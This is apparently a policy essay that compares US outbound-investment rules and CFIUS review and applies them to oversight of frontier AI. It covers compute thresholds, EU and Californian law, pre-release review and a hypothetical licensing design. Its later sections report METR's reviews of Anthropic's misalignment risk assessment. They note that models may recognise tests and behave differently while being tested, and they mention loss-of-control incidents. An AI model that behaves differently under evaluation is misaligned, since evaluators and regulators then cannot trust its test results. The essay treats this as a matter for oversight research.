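In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone settles the details. The proposed ban on investing in Chinese AI developers is a rule with very little detail. It would be cheaper to apply than the current tests, but the losses from blocking valuable deals could outweigh the saving.

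### What investors spend

Federal agencies have to estimate how much work a new form will cause. In US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Notifications*, the estimate for the 2024 rule, officials expected around 180 investors a year to file. They thought each notification would take 50 to 90 hours, at $221 to $290 an hour for lawyers and company staff. One notification would therefore cost between:

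50 × $221 = $11,050 and 90 × $290 = $26,100

Treasury estimated that investors would spend $3.5 million to $8.3 million a year on notifications. Its figures imply 318 notifications a year, but the actual number has been about 57, or 18 per cent of that. At Treasury's estimated cost per filing, investors have been spending about $0.6 million to $1.5 million a year.

Even the top of that range is only about 0.13 per cent of a $20 million investment. But for Amidi, whose Chinese fund put $92,478 into a robotics company, a notification would have cost between 12 and 28 per cent of the investment. The US Treasury expected the rule to affect mostly large institutions, but individual investors and entrepreneurs have filed too.

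Treasury's estimate includes the time an investor spends checking a deal only if the investor ends up notifying Treasury. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors check ten deals they don't report for every one they do, and that each check costs $10,000. The unreported checks would add $5.7 million a year, nearly four times the highest estimate for the notifications themselves. The estimate also excludes the profit an investor gives up by dropping a harmless deal because finding out whether it is legal costs too much.

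Four commenters on the U.S. Department of the Treasury's cost estimates focused mainly on this checking. One warned that investors would pass the expense on to the businesses they fund. Treasury replied that the costs would be "relatively modest compared to the size of potential investment opportunities", and that some investors would spend nothing extra because they already research their targets.

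That is probably true of questions about ownership, but it is less convincing for AI, since an investor in a chatbot company has little commercial reason to count the operations in a training run. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Up and Running*, a briefing on the final rule, tells investors to expect new kinds of technical due diligence on their targets.

Treasury could have reduced some of this work by answering questions about particular deals. It declined in 2024, saying that advisory opinions "would not be an efficient allocation of resources" for the office that runs the programme, given how complex and numerous the deals might be. Treasury was considering only its officials' time. If it spent a week on a question and published the answer, 20 law firms might each save a week. Congress has since told Treasury to offer the opinions.

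Under the proposed 2026 rule, investors in an AI company would no longer need to know how much compute the company used to train its models. But according to Rhodium Group, they would have to notify Treasury of deals with companies that develop or produce any chips not covered by the rule's investment ban, including companies that test and assemble them. They would also have to report deals involving equipment for older kinds of chips.

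The biotechnology ban would also raise technical questions. According to WilmerHale, it would cover companies that use biological systems to make certain materials, including protective coatings and cement, if the product "exhibits novel or enhanced properties". An investor in a Chinese paint company could need a materials scientist to judge whether the paint meets that description.

### What the government spends

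Treasury expected to spend $4 million to $8 million building computer systems for the outbound programme and $2 million to $3 million a year maintaining them. It estimated staff costs at less than $2 million for the 2025 fiscal year and expected them to rise as enforcement grew. If maintenance and staff together cost $5 million a year, each notification would cost Treasury about $88,000, more than three times what it expected an investor to spend on one.

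The cost per notification makes the programme look worse than it is, because the money also pays for guidance and for finding unreported deals. The figure is high partly because a self-assessed system has fixed costs, which here are divided among few notifications. Most of the computer costs, for example, would be the same with 1,000 notifications a year.

Egan and colleagues report that the defence bill containing the COINS Act authorised up to $150 million for the programme, while Treasury's pending request was for less than $10 million and seven new employees. The authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later. Seven people could easily read five notifications a month, but they would have more trouble searching for hidden investments in AI, chips and biotechnology, which would be most of the work created by a broader ban. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the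 law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that he expected the changes to be "more enforcement-minded".

CFIUS's costs are harder to add up because they fall on many agencies. The 2018 law authorised $20 million a year until 2023 for a common fund, but agencies also pay for reviews from their own budgets. In its annual report, CFIUS describes how it recruits staff but doesn't say how many it has.

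Its published times do allow a rough estimate of the workload. In 2025, 93 notices stayed in the first review and 114 went to investigation, while the 140 declarations took an average of 30.1 days each, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). Using the average times for notices that closed at each stage, and ignoring funding lapses, the total is:

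(93 × 45.4) + (114 × 82.8) + (140 × 30.1) ≈ 17,900 case-days

Dividing by 365 gives about 49 open cases on an average day. Several agencies may work on each one, and they also have to monitor old agreements and look for deals that nobody filed.

Committees can also fall behind when their caseload grows. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2018 that CFIUS's caseload had grown by 55 per cent between 2011 and 2016 while its staff had grown by 11 per cent. Congress then widened the committee's powers and gave it special authority to hire faster. The workload may grow again, because the administration said in August 2026 that it would seek to expand CFIUS's jurisdiction over critical technology and to monitor certain greenfield investments, in which a foreign company builds a new business instead of buying one.

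Enforcement adds to the cost, because a presidential decision at the end of a review can take years of lawyers' time to enforce. After President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, the Justice Department had to go to court, filing what the law firm Paul, Weiss calls the first complaint to enforce such an order.

Companies pay part of the cost of review through filing fees. Under the schedule Treasury adopted in 2020, a notice is free for a deal worth less than $500,000 and costs $300,000 for one worth $750 million or more. The buyer of the $50 million stake in the Californian chip start-up would pay $75,000. A declaration is free, which is another reason to try one first.

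Delay can cost much more than the fee. If the start-up could earn 10 per cent a year on the $50 million, a three-month wait would cost it:

$50 million × 10% × 0.25 = $1.25 million

No official total includes this expense or the expense of outbound checks on deals that turn out to be unrestricted. A full comparison would have to include both, so we can't tell from the public figures which system is cheaper for society. The figures do show that investors pay for most of the routine work under the outbound rule, and that taxpayers pay for more of it under CFIUS.

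### The knowledge each system needs

While drafting, Treasury needed people who understood how compute relates to a model's abilities and could list the known Chinese models, so that it could choose the lowest compute threshold. Investors need similar knowledge every time they consider a Chinese AI company, because someone has to estimate its compute and decide whether its changes to another firm's model are substantive. If 50 funds consider the same start-up, they may do the same research 50 times and reach different answers.

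This weakens the usual argument that rules are cheap to apply. To obey the outbound rule, a fund needs facts held by a company in another country, and a clearer rule doesn't make those facts easier to get. Kaplow thought people were more likely to follow a rule if they could cheaply find out how it applied to them. When finding out is expensive, some investors will guess, and cautious ones will avoid deals the rule allows.

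CFIUS constantly needs experts, but it can't be sure which kinds it will need. Notices involving makers of semiconductors and other electronic components rose from four in 2024 to 17 in 2025, and those involving aerospace products rose from six to 13. In July 2026 CFIUS published a list of eight kinds of risk, including the security of personal data, the reliability of supplies and how close a property is to a military base. An engineer who can assess a chip design may know nothing about these risks.

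The committee also needs people who can judge the buyer. CFIUS reviewed 166 deals involving American critical technology companies in 2025, and intelligence agencies examined the relevant ones for signs that a country or company was buying up a technology as part of a coordinated strategy. Their findings are classified, and a private investor couldn't do this work however much it spent.

Officials who review many deals can reuse what they learn. If a foreign fund appears in several cases, later teams can start from the first team's file. American venture funds compete with one another, so they have little reason to share their research on a Chinese start-up, although their law firms may learn something from one client that helps them advise the next.

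### Whether an investor can find out

Training compute is easier to discover than it may sound, as long as the developer cooperates. An investor can estimate it from the model's size and training data, then check the answer against the hardware:

training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × the chip's top speed per second × the share of that speed it achieved

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on chips that can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran at a third of their top speed, which is common in large training runs, the total is:

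(2.8 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.33 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That agrees with the estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens. A start-up that has published nothing could show an investor its cloud bills and training logs, and an engineer could check whether they were consistent.

The estimate needs to be exact only if the model is close to a threshold. V3 would be notifiable even if the figure were wrong by a factor of two. The small consumer chatbot in the earlier example, at 8.4 × 10²² operations, is much closer to the 10²³ threshold. If its developer had told the investor that the chips ran at 33 per cent of their top speed when they actually ran at 40 per cent, the true figure would be just over 10²³, and the fund would have failed to report a notifiable deal. The start-up's bills would also leave out the compute used to train any model it had distilled.

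End users are harder to check. The investor can ask for contracts and a customer list, but the start-up might sell through a reseller without knowing who uses the product. If the start-up has released its model openly, anyone can download it, including an army. A start-up with a secret military contract may not be allowed to mention it.

One commenter told the U.S. Department of the Treasury that regulatory changes in China were making it harder to get information on companies there. Investors often hire specialist firms to do this research, but that has also become risky. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that does background research on companies, and detained five of its employees.

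American intelligence agencies may know that a company has a military customer that an investor could not find. Under the 2024 rule, the Treasury Secretary can publicly name a company that does restricted work to warn investors, but Treasury expected to use this power rarely. The government could therefore know that a deal was dangerous while a careful investor concluded that it was allowed. Under committee review, the officials with the information would decide whether to allow the deal.

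Committee review wouldn't solve the problem when neither the investor nor the government knows enough about the company, since American officials can't inspect a start-up in Shanghai. Much of CFIUS's advantage in expertise comes from the sensitive business being in the United States, where officials can examine it.

### Treasury's Office of Research and Analysis

In 2025 Treasury created an Office of Research and Analysis inside the Office of Investment Security, which runs both systems. CFIUS describes it as an in-house technical branch of scientists, engineers and data specialists who investigate and review foreign investments. Treasury apparently wanted more technical help of its own, even though CFIUS can already draw on departments such as Defense and Energy.

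The new office will have to compete for staff. Ordinary federal salaries stop at just under $200,000, and leading AI companies pay experienced engineers several times that. CFIUS can use its hiring authority to recruit people more quickly, but faster hiring won't close the pay gap. A small office also can't employ a specialist in every field that might come up, so it will probably still need to borrow experts from other agencies for unusual cases.

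CFIUS describes the office's work in terms of foreign investments, but its staff could also help with the outbound programme. They could check an investor's compute estimate, or help write an advisory opinion on whether a start-up's changes to an open model were substantive. They could also tell the officials who draft the rule when a definition no longer matches how engineers build models. A venture fund that pays for the same research has no reason to share it with Treasury unless it has to file a notification.

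## What carries over to the oversight of frontier AI

Treasury's new scientists could examine an AI model as well as an investment in the company that made it. A government could have officials assess models, or it could have developers classify their own work, as investors do under a self-assessed ban. The better choice depends partly on whether the government wants to regulate who funds a developer, when the developer starts a large training run, or how it releases the finished model.

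### Funding, training and release

Funding is the closest match to the two American systems. Officials already see hundreds of investments a year, many on standard terms, and an outside investor has to ask the company for the facts. But a government has much less reason to control funding when it can regulate the developer itself. The US government can give orders to a laboratory in San Francisco but not to one in Shanghai, and cutting off the San Francisco laboratory's funding would also stop its harmless work.

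A self-assessed threshold suits a large training run better than it suits an investment. The developer plans how many chips it will use and for how long, so it knows its training compute without asking anyone else for information. It can also halt the run or keep the finished model on its own servers. Officials who had to approve a run in advance would have little to examine, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. If developers had to report these runs, officials would at least know that a powerful model was coming.

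By the time a model is released, officials can test the model itself. If customers use it through the developer's servers, the developer can undo the release by switching it off. But once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and no order will recover every copy.

| Decision | Number of cases | How alike they are | Whether someone can undo it | Who has the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
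| Funding a developer | Hundreds a year already reach officials | Often similar terms, varied companies | Partly, by selling the stake | The company, then the investor |
| Starting a large training run | Dozens a year at most thresholds in use | Alike in compute, unknown in ability | Mostly, before anyone uses the model | The developer |
| Releasing a model on the developer's servers | Dozens a year | Varied | Access yes, harm already done no | The developer, and officials if they test it |
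| Publishing a model's weights | Dozens a year | Varied | Hardly at all | The same, until anyone can examine it |

By Epoch AI's rough count, more than 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ training operations by June 2025, or a little over one a month after GPT-4's release. The pace has probably risen since then.

### Why release favours review

With so few cases, a government can't spread the work of writing a detailed rule over many decisions, which was Kaplow's condition for preferring one. The cases also differ, so a rule written in response to a model that is dangerous because it finds flaws in software could easily miss one that is dangerous because it helps with a step in making a virus.

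The benefit of reviewing a model before release, instead of running the same review afterwards, depends mostly on how much harm officials could no longer prevent. Let *q* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that reviewers catch, *H* the harm such a model would do, and *u* the share of that harm that a later order couldn't stop. If the review takes *T* days and each day of delay costs *d*, it should come first when:

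*q* × *s* × *u* × *H* > *T* × *d*

Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in a hundred is dangerous, reviewers catch half of those, a dangerous model does $100 billion of harm, and each day's delay costs $5 million. If the weights are published, perhaps 80 per cent of the harm can't be prevented after release. Review then prevents an expected $400 million of such harm, which justifies a wait of up to 80 days. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the share might be 20 per cent, which reduces the figure to $100 million and the wait to 20 days. A law that set the same deadline for both kinds of release would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

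### What happened when Washington began reviewing releases

The United States has been trying something like release review since June 2026, without a law establishing it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June asked the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model qualified for special handling. Officials decide whether a model qualifies, and developers can't look up the test.

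The order disclaimed any intention to create a mandatory licence, but on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them out of public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critique by the think tank Center for American Progress, reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

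The GPT-5.6 delay lasted 12 days, far less than most CFIUS reviews, but the time a review takes is still a serious objection. An early draft of the June order gave the government access up to 90 days before release, and the signed version cut this to 30. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* welcomed the change because 90 days is "more than an entire product cycle". In a review that long, officials could still be assessing a model when its successor was already in training.

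Expertise is scarcer than the small caseload suggests. If developers released 40 covered models a year and each review took 30 days, officials would have on average:

(40 × 30) ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3 open cases

CFIUS had about 49 cases by the earlier estimate. But each AI case needs people who can test the limits of a new model, and the government would struggle to hire them. Rival companies may also launch models in the same month, so an office staffed for three cases might face eight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, to test models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could launch it once a deadline passed, so the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI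 could keep up with the testing.

The power to approve models can also be used for political pressure. The Center for American Progress describes how a President could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or let one party's national committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the other's. The James Madison Institute worries that an administration could extract concessions from developers that can't earn revenue until it approves their models. In its example, the administration starts with a reasonable demand to see a model and ends up controlling what the model may output.

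These dangers are greater than in the U.S. Steel case, because a frontier model supplies information to millions of people. However, the 2026 arrangement is a poor guide to how a proper committee would behave. CFIUS has a statute, deadlines, a safe harbour and an annual report, whereas the administration finished its framework for AI models in August and declined to publish it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), outsiders still don't know which models it covers. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the President could not lawfully have used the June order to impose a mandatory licence without authority from Congress. The critics have shown that unwritten review is open to abuse, and the Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

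### Compute lines in European and Californian law

AI law already relies on self-assessment. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure at which the outbound rule bans a deal. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

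Crossing the European threshold only creates a presumption of risk. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. Developers therefore classify the clear cases themselves, and officials decide the doubtful ones. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model.

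California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments.

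Nobody at the state approves any of this in advance. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. For the smallest company in the large-developer class, that is at most:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 per cent of annual revenue

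An investor who breaks the outbound rule can owe a penalty of twice the value of the deal. California's SB 53 relies much more on publicity, which lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, a Washington think tank.

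Treasury wants to abandon compute thresholds because they went out of date, and frontier AI laws that use them have the same weakness. But an outdated threshold does less damage in these laws. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the European threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, while a harmless Chinese company loses its American investors if it crosses Treasury's. The bigger worry is capable models that stay below the threshold, such as small ones distilled from large ones. If size were the only test, their developers would have no obligations to the public.

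### What METR found in Anthropic's self-assessment

A developer that has paid for a training run has a stronger motive than any investor to judge the resulting model safe, because an investor can look for another company to invest in. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment gave outsiders an unusual chance to check such a judgment.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In a series of numbered claims, the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It also listed doubts, including that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

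METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

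A verdict of low risk that depends on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each new model. If Anthropic used the same methods on a much more capable model and again reported low risk, METR might no longer have its reason for agreeing, but the report would look much the same to the public.

The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had carefully read everything Anthropic published would have judged the monitoring too favourably. This is a problem for laws like SB 53, which depend on outsiders judging a company by its published documents.

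METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

In November METR published two further studies, for which Anthropic gave it far more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous risk report. Under the outbound rule, an investor can misjudge which side of a line a deal falls on, but Treasury draws the line. A company following its own safety policy both sets the threshold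 and judges whether its models have crossed it.

In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and CFIUS handles it by giving officials the full file under a duty of confidentiality. A private reviewer that publishes its work with the company's permission can't offer the public the same assurance.

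This evidence comes from one company, which volunteered for outside scrutiny. METR's reviews can't show whether developers that allow no outside scrutiny are more or less careful. The reviews do show that a self-assessment can reach a defensible answer without good enough reasons, and that people with access can tell when this has happened.

### When to move from principles to rules

METR and Anthropic could disagree about methods partly because nobody has settled how a developer should prove that a model is safe. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) asked how specific the law should be in the meantime. Their principles, such as "Systems should be safe and secure", are much like the standards of investment law. An example of a rule is a requirement to test for dangerous abilities by a named protocol. Rules trade flexibility for certainty, and they can encourage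 box-ticking. A regulator can use a principle before it knows which behaviour would best achieve its aim.

"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that governments start with principles, closely supervise how developers follow them, and urgently hire people who can do that supervision. Requirements should probably become more specific as knowledge improves. For each of nine safety practices, such as testing models and securing weights, the paper considers how specific requirements should be at most and who should specify them. A government could therefore set exact rules for reporting incidents while leaving open how to test for dangerous abilities.

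The advice assumes that risks from frontier models are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. METR's reviews fit the first two assumptions quite well. If experts with access to an internal report can't confidently rule out misalignment, a regulator could hardly write a test that would.

Later campaigners have disputed what should follow from the third assumption. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" and called for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The two positions are closer than they sound, because developers may know most about how to test a model and still be the wrong people to decide when the result is good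 enough.

Vague wording can also make a duty impossible to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that regulators will have to define a "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of which incidents count was still not settled. Incident reporting seems ready for exact rules sooner than model testing, because officials need comparable reports and can list the events they want reported.

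SB 53 follows only part of the 2024 advice. It lets developers write their own frameworks under broad headings, which is consistent with the advice for this stage, but it doesn't provide the close supervision recommended alongside them. Unless people read the frameworks critically and ask for the missing evidence, a state that starts with principles may never learn enough to write good rules.

### The MONITOR Act and its rivals

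Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would be central to checking models. The bill would in effect give the administration's current practice a legal basis.

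The MONITOR Act would go further than CFIUS in one respect. Most companies can close a deal without filing with CFIUS, but under the Act a covered developer would have to wait before closing one.

The bill is not law, and if it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Schiff would have to introduce it again in a Congress that Democrats will control. Two House proposals compete with it. Hashim and colleagues call Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally and again before release. Most of it would take 18 months to come into effect, so any compute trigger in it could be out of date by then. All three proposals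 would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

Earlier bills proposed other combinations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing at the Department of Energy for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model. This power avoids delaying every release, but it does little about a model whose weights are already public.

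### One release under a mixed design

Suppose Congress combined these ideas. A developer would have to file before releasing a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if it was distilled from such a model, or if it beat every previously cleared model on a published test of hacking or biological skill. Developers would decide for themselves whether they had to file, and would face a large fine if they judged carelessly.

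A Californian company has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so it files a short form describing how the model differs from the company's last cleared model, its test results, its safeguards and how the company plans to release it. Officials have ten days to clear the model or open a full review. If the company had only made a cheaper version of its existing model, they would probably clear it within the week.

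But the new model breaks into twice as many test systems as its predecessor. Officials open a 30-day review, and government testers try the model with its safeguards switched off, which they can do because the company and its computers are within the government's reach. The testers find it can take over a type of controller that water utilities use. Intelligence officials add that a foreign group has been probing the same controllers, which the company could not have known.

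A flat rule would now have to ban the model or let it out. Officials instead negotiate conditions, as CFIUS does in a mitigation agreement:

- For 45 days only software makers and utilities may use the model, so that they can repair the flaws.
- After that the company may sell access through its servers, with identity checks for customers who want its hacking abilities.
- It keeps the weights private for a year and reports any serious misuse within a day.
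- It files again before any change that substantially increases the model's abilities.

In return, the company gets a form of safe harbour, but a weaker one than CFIUS gives, because the clearance lapses if substantial new evidence of danger appears. Officials can usually know the main facts about a share purchase when they clear it, but people keep discovering new abilities in a model for months after release, often by connecting it to better tools. A permanent promise not to reopen the case would therefore be reckless. The company can't plan around its clearance as easily as Nippon Steel can plan around its agreement.

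### Where the design could fail

The public would wait 10 + 30 + 45 = 85 days for this model, close to the 90 days that critics thought was longer than a product cycle. By then a competitor might have launched something similar. If the competitor were Chinese and published its model's weights, the American review would have protected the water utilities only for as long as the lead lasted. The administration's current framework has the same limit. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says that it relies on companies that want to be in the government's good graces, and that "China doesn't care about that". The 45 days are still useful if the utilities install the repairs, and this is the best argument for choosing a condition with a definite purpose over a general delay.

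The trigger could also miss a model that should be reviewed. A developer might test carelessly, stop a training run just below the threshold, or test in good faith and still miss an ability that users discover within a week. Models that recognise tests make this worse, because a low score might mean only that the model behaved differently during the test. Random checks on models whose developers didn't file would catch some of these cases, for the same reason random audits would help Treasury.

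Reviewing models at release may also be too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, and the groups that wrote to the Senate complained about loss-of-control incidents with models that companies hadn't yet released. A committee that waits for a release filing would learn of such a model after the harm. Testing before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would address this, but it would require more reviews and would place officials permanently inside private laboratories.

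The hardest choice is what happens when officials miss the deadline. If the developer may then launch, an understaffed office approves models by default, and a hostile administration could make the law ineffective by not hiring. If the developer must keep waiting, the office can hold back a model for months without giving a reason, and a President gains the leverage that both think tanks fear. The arithmetic above is a reason to make the default depend on how the model is released. When time runs out, a developer could launch a model on its own servers, because officials can still order it offline. A developer that wants to publish the weights would have to keep waiting, but would have a right to a quick court hearing.

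A court could enforce the deadline more easily than it could police the bargaining, because few companies would sue over a condition that hurt them less than another month's delay, even if it had nothing to do with safety. Much would depend on who ran the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that in the version of the bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the office's head without a Senate vote. Publishing each set of conditions, with only the dangerous technical details removed, would let rivals and reporters see whether a company had made its model safer or just given the administration something it wanted.
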